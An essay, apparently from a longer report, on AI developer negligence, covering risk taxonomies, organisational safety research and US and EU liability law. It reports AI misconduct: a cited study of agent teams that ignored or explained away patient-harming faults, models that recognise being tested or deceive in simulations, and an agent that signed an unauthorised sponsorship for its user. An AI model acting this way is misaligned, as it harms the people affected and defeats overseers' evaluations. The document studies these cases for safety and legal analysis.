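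These standards cover procedure. A coder can check much more easily whether a company wrote a halting plan than whether the plan's limits were low enough. Even so, a company that ignores its own test results is careless, whether or not anyone knows how to make its system safe.

Designers also cannot excuse themselves by saying they never discovered a danger if they refused to look for it. LawTeacher's *IBA v EMI Electronics Ltd* (2018) summarises a British case about a television mast. After trouble with a similar mast, the client asked for reassurance and suggested tests. The designers insisted none were needed, and the mast collapsed three years after its construction because of uneven ice on its stays. The court found the designers negligent, partly because they had failed to identify this risk.

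A developer that has run every known test and still can't tell whether its system is safe has one precaution left, which is not to build or release it. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. By the same reasoning, building or releasing the system could be negligent even if the developer does everything else with great care.

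Whether a developer is negligent under the Hand formula for releasing without a pause depends on what the pause would achieve. Suppose five developers are considering a six-month pause to improve their tests, and the disaster they fear would cost $1 trillion. If all five wait, the public loses $10 billion in delayed benefits, but the probability of disaster falls by two percentage points, which is worth $20 billion. If only one waits, the public loses $1 billion because that developer's customers switch to the other four, but the probability falls by only 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $500 million.

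On these figures, all five should wait, but no single developer is negligent for going ahead. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The result would be different for a developer far ahead of its competitors, because its pause would reduce the risk much more. People who regard reasonable care as a right might not excuse even the five, since a company's duty to strangers does not disappear because four others neglect theirs.

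If going ahead is unjustified, "negligent" may also be too mild a word for it. *Catastrophic Liability* observes that frontier developers speak openly about the dangers they see in AI. A company that has warned the public about a catastrophe can't claim that the catastrophe was unforeseeable, so going ahead without justification would be reckless. The company's best defence is that the benefits justify the risk, which requires estimating both. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against letting developers confidently predict the benefits while arguing that the harms can't be predicted.

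## What would change in safety research

A taxonomy can influence research by giving researchers a reason to leave some risks out. In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, for example, Shah and colleagues explain why they chose to work on misuse and misalignment but not on mistakes or structural risks.

### Why DeepMind set mistakes aside

The plan by Shah and colleagues addresses incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They think an AI system is much less likely to cause such an incident by mistake than through misuse or misalignment. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made human mistakes extremely unlikely to cause harm on that scale, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Defences that let a system withstand deliberate attacks should also contain its own mistakes. Many people are also working to make AI systems more capable, which should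 prevent mistakes caused by a lack of skill or information.

They name two exceptions. An AI system doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without realising what the technology could do, and military competition might lead a country to deploy AI despite the risks.

They leave out structural risks partly because each one may need its own solution, but they think their research could still help. For example, if developers learn to train models towards any target, governments could require models to follow loosely worded rules.

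These are sensible reasons for a technical team to spend its time elsewhere. The four areas can overlap, so Shah and colleagues also recommend combining measures when a scenario involves more than one area.

However, their argument about mistakes depends on developers continuing to take precautions. They say only briefly that the risk will stay low "as long as we continue to apply these" precautions to AI, and apart from the military example, they don't discuss how likely developers are to do that. They do warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety, but they leave that problem to governance, outside the plan's technical research. The careless water company would not have met this condition, because it skipped an ordinary test.

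Kroll and colleagues describe a similar gap in older industries. Engineers often estimate the risk of a disaster by multiplying the failure rates of individual parts. They tend to use rates for properly maintained parts and seldom include the chance that nobody maintains them properly.

Suppose standard precautions prevent 95% of serious AI mistakes wherever developers apply them, and developers apply them in 80% of equally risky deployments. Then 24% of the original risk remains, and 20 of those 24 percentage points come from the deployments without precautions. Improving the precautions so that they prevent 99% of mistakes would lower the remaining risk to about 21%. Persuading developers to use the existing precautions in 95% of deployments would lower it to about 10%. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, research into why developers skip precautions would prevent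 more harm than research into better precautions.

### What is known about developers' conduct

Some of the best recent evidence comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which gives the judgement of more than 100 expert contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In some prominent cases, researchers had known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act.

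Sexualised images of children are one example, and Casper and colleagues consider the science of preventing them comparatively mature. Developers can filter abuse material out of training data, and platforms can use tools that detect it. The main difficulties are getting companies to adopt these measures and making safeguards that users can't remove. Casper and colleagues cite a Unicef estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in one year.

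A careful developer could not have prevented all of this, because people can remove the safeguards from models they download. Casper and colleagues also state a shared opinion about incidents in general and do not count how many were preventable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation, and compares AI companies' practices with those of older industries. The US aviation regulator expects failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. Some treat reaching a threshold as a reason not to release a model, and others as a reason to add particular protections. Companies often leave no safety margin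 for errors in their tests.

Some developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with models already on the market. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk could then climb without anyone noticing. NASA made a similar mistake when it judged each burned O-ring against the damage it had already accepted.

Outsiders know much less about how companies decide to use a new model internally, often before its public release. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that many companies have no formal process for this decision. Casper and colleagues add that some companies revised their safety frameworks after their models crossed earlier thresholds. Such a revision may reflect better evidence about the danger, or it may resemble NASA's repeated waivers of its own launch conditions. An outsider would need the company's internal records to tell which.

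Neither work grades individual companies, so neither can show which developers are careless. Ziosi and colleagues do give a rough idea of how often the difficulty lies in applying existing knowledge. They sort 39 open problems into three types: eight involve a lack of scientific agreement, 19 arise because frontier AI fits badly with established methods, and 12 are shortcomings in implementation, where there is agreement about what to do. These counts don't measure the problems' importance, but they suggest that implementation deserves a substantial share of the research.

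### Precautions that companies know about and don't use

A negligence category would lead researchers to ask which known precautions a developer left out, and what those precautions would have cost. To answer the first question, researchers would need a list of the ways a system could fail and a record of what the developer did about each.

Hazard analysis can supply the list. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, a team takes each quantity in a system and asks what would happen if there were none of it, more of it or less of it. At the water company, a team would have asked what the agent does when there is no chlorine reading. If nobody knew, they would then have run the tester's experiment. In a related method, failure mode and effects analysis, a team records how each part of a system could fail, what would follow and which safeguards exist.

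These methods suit systems with a fixed purpose and predictable parts, so they may work better for the water agent than for a general-purpose chatbot. Ziosi and colleagues report early attempts to adapt them, for example by starting from a model's abilities and the tools it can access. Companies have used many AI safeguards for only a short time, so it is also hard to say how well they work.

The cost of precautions has received less attention, although the Hand formula requires it. Many safety regulators ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which also requires some estimate of cost. In the Deepwater Horizon case, the judge could compare two estimates for the missing cement log. A comparable record for AI would list the staff time, computing and delay that each test required, along with the faults it found. These records would not always favour more testing, because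 realistic evaluations can be slow and expensive, especially if they need many qualified participants.

### Following a warning through a company

Researchers could also study what happens to a warning after somebody raises it. Near-miss reporting is a good starting point, because a company's own tests reveal many faults that public incident databases exclude. For each report, the company could record who read it, how long they took to reply and what they decided. The tester's unopened email would then have been recorded as an unanswered warning.

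Such records would also help with the selection problem in disaster inquiries. A complete log would include warnings that managers ignored without anything going wrong, so researchers could compare how often projects went wrong when managers acted on a warning and when they didn't.

Companies may not interpret their own records fairly. Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed or injured several patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they repeatedly discounted reports of trouble. A company would find it harder to mislead independent investigators, like those who studied the Uber crash.

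Independent assessment is hard to arrange, though. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the developer often chooses and pays the outside assessor, decides what the assessor may examine, and can sometimes block publication. Proposed remedies include funding assessments from a common pool, having a regulator rotate the assessors, and giving assessors a legal right to publish critical findings.

Safety-culture surveys can show whether employees expect a warning to have any effect. An anonymous survey should ask whether people feel free to object, whether anyone has to respond to an objection, and whether managers have ever delayed a launch because of one. The first question isn't enough, because Thiokol's engineers, who objected to the Challenger launch in front of NASA, might well have said yes. Employees may still give the answers their company wants, so researchers should compare the results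 with the warning log.

An auditor can then compare a company's promises with its practice. If the company has promised not to release a model above some level of risk, the auditor could ask for the dated test results, the name of the person who can stop a release, and a record of any time that person tried. Casper and colleagues report that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI. Kroll and colleagues warn that audits and documentation can become rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. Researchers should therefore check whether companies that do well in audits also have fewer serious faults.

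Much of this is already on research agendas. Ziosi and colleagues cover hazard analysis, incident and near-miss reporting, the independence of assessors and decisions about internal use. Casper and colleagues include a short section on organisational safety and call for clear ways to escalate concerns inside companies. A negligence category would mostly raise the priority of these topics.

Both agendas leave important gaps. Ziosi and colleagues exclude communication, monitoring and record-keeping as general subjects to keep their project manageable, but these are the areas where the water company failed. Casper and colleagues exclude research on AI policy, although they say technical solutions will be far from sufficient without it. Neither group treats the cost of precautions as a separate subject.

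### When the team is made of AI agents

AI systems now do some of the jobs in which a worker might notice a fault. Casper and colleagues report that developers use AI to build new models and automate safety evaluations, and that this makes it harder for companies to know whether their oversight works.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents doing the same job. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers then tested the program on another 100, including 28 patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

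The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Each team had eight programmers and a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for the other two.

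The pattern was different when the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't assume that a team will be careful just because the same model is careful alone or a similar team did well on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often. Agents that saw a problem outside their own part were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

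The researchers then tried several changes. In one, the manager made a programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. In another, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, and how much of that gain remained after the researchers controlled for testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix.

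| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain remaining | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points | 62% |

The safety lead seems to have helped mainly because more teams tested the program and fixed what they found. The document hardly affected testing, but probably made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program. Using both was the most reliable arrangement. A safety lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models, and the group chat's gain was not statistically significant. On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for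 safety.

Diffusion of responsibility explains the recommender results less well, because testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The model that read the sepsis transcripts also had each program's results, which could have caused hindsight bias, although it had to quote evidence for every judgement. All the teams used Claude models, and the researchers designed the tasks so that safety and business goals would conflict.

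Even so, this kind of experiment has an advantage over a disaster inquiry, because researchers can repeat a scenario with AI agents under different chains of command, while investigators could not rerun the Challenger launch. The results may not carry over to people, who worry about their jobs and remember how others were treated for complaining. The findings are more directly relevant to companies that use teams of agents, which now have published evidence that a team may miss dangers a single agent would catch, and that a safety lead with written requirements can help.

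### Misalignment at careful companies

Organisational research would not solve misalignment. Srinivasan and colleagues treated the single agent as the standard because its developer had already trained it to behave well. If the underlying model had learned a harmful goal, the safety lead would probably have it too, since it runs on the same model.

Casper and colleagues write that current tests can't rule out a particular harmful ability or behaviour. Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that its own evaluations could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned. A developer could therefore answer every warning, welcome independent auditors and let its safety staff stop any release, and still release a misaligned system without knowing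 it.

Shah and colleagues are most concerned about a system that behaves well during evaluation while pursuing a goal it knows its developers don't want. They say it is unclear whether their approach to overseeing such systems will work in practice. Moving alignment researchers from this problem to studying how companies handle email would lose more than it gained.

The choice is rarely that stark, because auditors, safety engineers and sociologists could do most of the organisational work. They would compete with alignment researchers more for money than for talent. Alignment research also depends partly on their work. For example, a reliable test for deception would protect the public only if companies ran it and held back the models that failed. DeepMind could therefore keep its four areas of risk and its focus on misuse and misalignment, and also ask how often developers apply the precautions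 it recommends in each area.

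## How courts and statutes judge an AI developer's care

Most taxonomies of AI risk omit negligence, but the law already covers it. In common-law countries, people generally owe others reasonable care in whatever they do, so an injured person can sue an AI developer for negligence even if no legislature has passed a law about AI. By October 2026, OpenAI already faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

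A negligence claim is harder to win than to file, because the claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and injury, and each of these can be difficult to prove when the harm came through an AI system.

### Where proof is difficult

The water company's victims could easily show that it owed them a duty, because it sold its agent to run their water supply and the water injured them physically. It is less clear what a developer owes to strangers whom one of its users attacks. A woman is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

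In American courts, a defendant seldom has a duty to protect others from a third party's crimes unless the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. A claimant can try to avoid this rule by arguing that the AI developer helped create the danger rather than merely failing to stop it.

A developer can also argue that the user's crime broke the chain of causation, but this argument is less convincing if the missing precaution was meant to prevent that kind of act. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that others cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who gets instructions for a chemical weapon by telling a model that he wants to defend people against it. The model may have questioned him as thoroughly as a reasonable person would, but the developer could still be careless if it had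 no system for spotting suspicious requests.

Breach is hard to prove when nobody can fully explain why a system behaved as it did. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that developers can't predict which false statement a model will make, and users can't predict every step an agent will take. A court can ask whether that general kind of failure was foreseeable, but it still has to divide fault between the developer and the user. *Operational Agency* describes how this becomes harder when agents create other agents. For example, a user might ask for a report on market trends, and the agent might create helper agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The paper suggests examining the system's safety features as evidence of how careful its makers were.

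Yao explains that under a California law, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

Even a claimant who obtains a developer's internal records needs an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work at frontier developers and may still own shares in them. Others depend on the developers for model access. Few specialists may want to testify against a developer.

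Developers also owe only a narrow duty of care over financial loss, so a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent would probably lose a negligence claim against the agent's maker. Ramakrishnan compares the maker to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking plausibly about the markets. If a stranger buys shares because of what the parrot said and loses money, the trader owes nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. A shopper wrongly locked inside a shop by its AI security agent would probably also have no claim against a developer that had failed to test the agent, because most common-law courts protect people from false imprisonment only when someone intends to confine them.

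### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Some scholars would avoid these problems by making developers liable however careful they were. One proposal treats an AI system as an employee, whose employer is liable for the wrongs it commits at work, and another treats it as a product, whose manufacturer is liable for its defects. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is a better basis for liability than either.

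If courts treat an AI system like an employee, liability depends on whether the system behaved reasonably. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made this up, a court could compare it to a professional who invents an answer. But if it found the answer in an unreliable database supplied by its developer, the chatbot may have done nothing unreasonable. The developer would then avoid this form of liability, even if it was careless to supply the database.

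Comparing an AI system's error rate with that of human professionals doesn't solve the problem. If nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, its error rate will be about the same as theirs, however high it is.

Product liability works better for many consumers, and Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may be right to use it as well. But it applies mainly to finished products that a company sells or distributes. It may not cover a model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally, a stolen model, or one that anyone can download for free. American state courts also haven't clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Negligence can cover all these cases because it concerns what the developer did.

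### A wider duty and a malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would still change negligence law in two ways. The first would fill gaps in the duty of care by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would cover the sales agent that commits fraud and a chatbot that traumatises a child with sexual conversations.

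He rejects broader duties because they would make too many people liable. If developers had to avoid causing any severe emotional distress, OpenAI might owe damages for retiring GPT-4o, since some users said they grieved for it. If everyone had to take care not to enable fraud, a programming teacher might be liable for a student who later committed fraud online.

One of his arguments for the new duty is that developers have promised governments they would guard against such behaviour. Governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises, so he thinks developers should not be able to deny the responsibility now.

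Ramakrishnan also cites a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee who had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known this employee might commit fraud. A newly released AI model has no track record, but researchers have observed models deceiving people in simulations, and Ramakrishnan thinks this is enough to make fraud foreseeable. He also argues that a developer is more closely connected to its agent's fraud than an employer is to an employee's, because the developer made the agent.

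His second reform concerns breach. Normally, a claimant has to produce some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let a jury decide the case. Courts make an exception for accidents that don't usually happen without negligence, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Ramakrishnan would extend this exception to AI systems that clearly malfunction, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. Proof of the malfunction would be enough to reach the jury, which could still decide that the developer had been careful.

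Courts would need a definition of malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests defining it as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful for a person, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. He expects that victims of the worst malfunctions could usually find other evidence of carelessness. The reform would mainly save them money and reduce their uncertainty, which would help them negotiate better settlements.

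The inference is fairer the more care reduces malfunctions. Suppose careful developers' chatbots handle 90% of all conversations. If careless developers' chatbots malfunction 100 times as often, about 92% of malfunctions come from careless developers, and the inference is sound. If they malfunction only three times as often, the figure is 25%, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the malfunction alone would usually be wrong. A judge would therefore want some evidence of how often well-tested chatbots fail in the same way.

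Two recent Florida cases, neither involving AI, show how far courts may be willing to go in presuming a defect or negligence. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reported that an appeals court had upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded, and had left in place a presumption that the product was defective. But Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* describes a November 2026 ruling that ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist because the trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer the motorcyclist was negligent unless he proved otherwise. Ramakrishnan mentions a stronger version of his doctrine that would require the developer to prove it took care, and judges might resist it for similar reasons.

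### The "reasonable agent" and the case for existing law

Yao tries to make breach easier to judge by listing features a reasonable AI agent should have. The agent should ask for confirmation before any high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or commits the user to a large payment. It should show its sources and how uncertain it is. During long tasks, it should check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer should also keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs are missing, a court could assume they would have counted against whoever controlled them.

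One of Yao's examples comes from a New York Times report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay that, but ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A spending limit or a request for confirmation would have prevented this, and a judge could check whether the agent had either safeguard without understanding how its model worked.

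However, Heyneman lost only money, so the developer might have owed him no duty in negligence, even if it had built none of these features. He might need Ramakrishnan's wider duty as well as Yao's standard, and even both might not be enough, because the agent made an unauthorised deal rather than defrauding him. The features also have to work in practice. If an agent asks for confirmation fifty times a day, its user may approve everything without reading it.

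Other scholars see little need for new rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators have repeatedly overreacted to new technology, from the printing press to video games. Dickinson adds that laws written for one technology go out of date, and that the largest companies tend to shape them to their own advantage. Fraud is still fraud when someone uses AI to commit it, on this view, and courts can adapt general rules as cases arise. Dickinson therefore thinks legal change in response to technology should be rare, modest and general.

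Hand's opinion about tugboat radios supports this view, since the court needed no radio statute to find the tugs unfit. Ramakrishnan shares much of Dickinson's confidence in general law, and judges could make the reforms he proposes. In 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and detailed regulation might be premature. He has since concluded that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that government officials or independent experts must be able to check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.

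Law that develops case by case needs courts to decide cases. When the parties settle, the victim may receive compensation, but other developers learn little about what care the law requires.

### What the lawsuits have decided

The first prominent case over a chatbot ended this way. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful relationship and that Character Technologies had been negligent. The companies argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

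In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, including negligence. At that stage, judges assume the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling showed only that Garcia had a legally plausible case. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and four related ones, as Ramakrishnan notes, so no jury decided whether Character Technologies had taken reasonable care.

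In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no finding of fault has been reported. In a court filing that November, the company blamed the son's misuse of ChatGPT, among other things. Misuse is a category of harm in risk taxonomies, but OpenAI is using it here as a defence. That defence should fail if a careful developer would have expected a distressed teenager to use the chatbot this way and would have prepared for it.

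Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three more suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. All three accuse OpenAI of negligence.

That month, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and misled consumers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. Florida had sued in June.

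These are consumer protection cases, so a state can win by proving that OpenAI deceived its customers, without proving that it fell below the standard of care. Some of the accusations go beyond negligence, such as the "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct" quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). Some of the states' demands are also unusually broad, and a judge who granted them would be doing much of a regulator's job. They would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless developers could show that the models were aligned with human values.

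The clearest finding against a company is a jury verdict on Tesla's Autopilot system. In April 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, reports that in August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages.

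The jury decided claims of defective design and inadequate warnings, not ordinary negligence. But it awarded punitive damages, which Florida allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. This suggests that the jury thought Tesla's conduct was much worse than careless. The verdict also shows that a user's obvious carelessness doesn't necessarily excuse the company that made the system.

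The judgment may not survive appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that such large awards discourage useful innovation.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

A claimant who reaches a jury may also find that jurors blame the AI system itself. The law doesn't treat an AI system as a person, so it can't be at fault or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to this blame in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online.

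The researchers first taught participants simplified tests for carelessness, causation and foreseeability. Each participant then read two of four short scenarios. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI agent deleted a business's data after the business had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.

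Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants who had given identical answers the first time reacted very differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
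| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all the AI's blame to the deployer. Participant B spread it in proportion to the original shares. Participant C gave the deployer less blame than before, although the deployer was responsible for putting the system to use. Allocations like participant C's can cost victims money, because in most states a victim's own share of fault reduces their compensation. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under participant A's allocation but only $75,000 under participant C's.

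In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Some of this shift was proportional, as with participant B. After allowing for that, victims or users still received extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether participants would change their findings to help the victim get paid. In some states, a victim who is at least 50% at fault receives nothing. The researchers explained such a rule to some participants and gave them a calculator that showed what each answer would cost. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold in either direction, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had learned only about rules without thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% while giving essentially the same reasons as before.

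Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. This would help a victim if blame had shifted to a user with no money, but not if it had shifted to the victim.

The experiment has several limitations. Participants decided alone, after reading a paragraph, with no lawyers to argue the facts. Listing the AI as an option may have encouraged them to blame it. No comparison group answered twice without hearing that the AI couldn't be at fault, so some people might have changed their answers anyway. Still, the experiment gives claimants' lawyers a good reason to explain early in a trial that the deployer chose to use the system. It also suggests a weakness in the malfunction doctrine, which would get more claimants to a jury but would not control whom the jury blamed.

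### Rules made in advance

Judges usually decide what care a developer should have taken only after someone has been hurt, while legislators and regulators can define it beforehand. The table gives the status of the main American and European measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care to prevent the largest models from causing or enabling catastrophes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
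| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Written safety protocols and incident reports | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Rules for automated decisions about people, with fault for discrimination split between developers and deployers | Enacted in May 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
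| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | Published in July 2025 |
| EU AI liability directive | Easier proof of fault and causation | Abandoned in 2025 |
| EU product liability directive | Liability for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness | Applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

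California's SB 1047 came closest to writing negligence into a statute about AI catastrophes. It would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer that had not taken reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied to the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure. Ramakrishnan notes that its introductory findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But its operative rules require developers to publish their own procedures for dealing with catastrophic risk, not to take reasonable care in general. Catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Ramakrishnan's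 proposed duty uses the same comparison with human crimes, but it would also cover harm to a single victim.

New York followed a similar path. The legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Under the new law, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, courts will decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. This rule applies to claims under the state's discrimination laws, so it would not help the family of someone harmed by a chatbot.

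The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. *Catastrophic Liability* explains that a model counts as one of these by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

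The EU's abandoned liability directive would have kept negligence but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. That would have helped claimants who can't examine a system's inner workings.

Under the new product liability rules, someone injured by a defective AI product won't have to prove that anyone was careless. The rules also include a presumption much like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. If a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use and causes the harm, a court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The rules cover physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and some data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer cheated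 by an AI sales agent would still have to rely on national law.

### Whether safety frameworks could set the standard of care

Frontier developers now publish frameworks describing which tests they will run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that American courts already consider voluntary standards when deciding what care is reasonable in negligence cases. The paper is referring to standards from bodies such as NIST, but a developer's own framework could also be useful evidence.

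If a company promised in its framework to run a test before release and then skipped it, the framework would show that the company knew about the danger and considered the test practical. A competitor's framework could be used the same way, just as Hand's opinion used the radios on some tugs as evidence against the tugs without them. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could go further after a catastrophe by penalizing a developer that omitted a precaution a comparable company used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm.

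Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. Victims can't sue under the act, but they could cite the violation in a negligence claim. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident. It is uncertain whether judges would apply this doctrine to rules a company wrote for itself.

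If each company's framework defined its legal duty, companies would promise less, because the one that promised the most would face the greatest risk of being sued. American courts have often dealt with this problem by treating a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care but not as the standard itself. The same approach would suit AI frameworks. A developer would have to explain any broken promises, and it could still be negligent if it kept promises that were too weak.

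Companies sometimes revise their frameworks after a model crosses a threshold. A developer that raised a threshold the week before release would have complied with its framework, but a court could still ask what evidence justified the change.

The frameworks also barely address most of the harms in the current lawsuits. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A framework can satisfy that law without covering how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. On that question, a court would learn more from the safeguards chatbot companies use, such as OpenAI's parental controls and break reminders.

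## Liability when the harm is catastrophic

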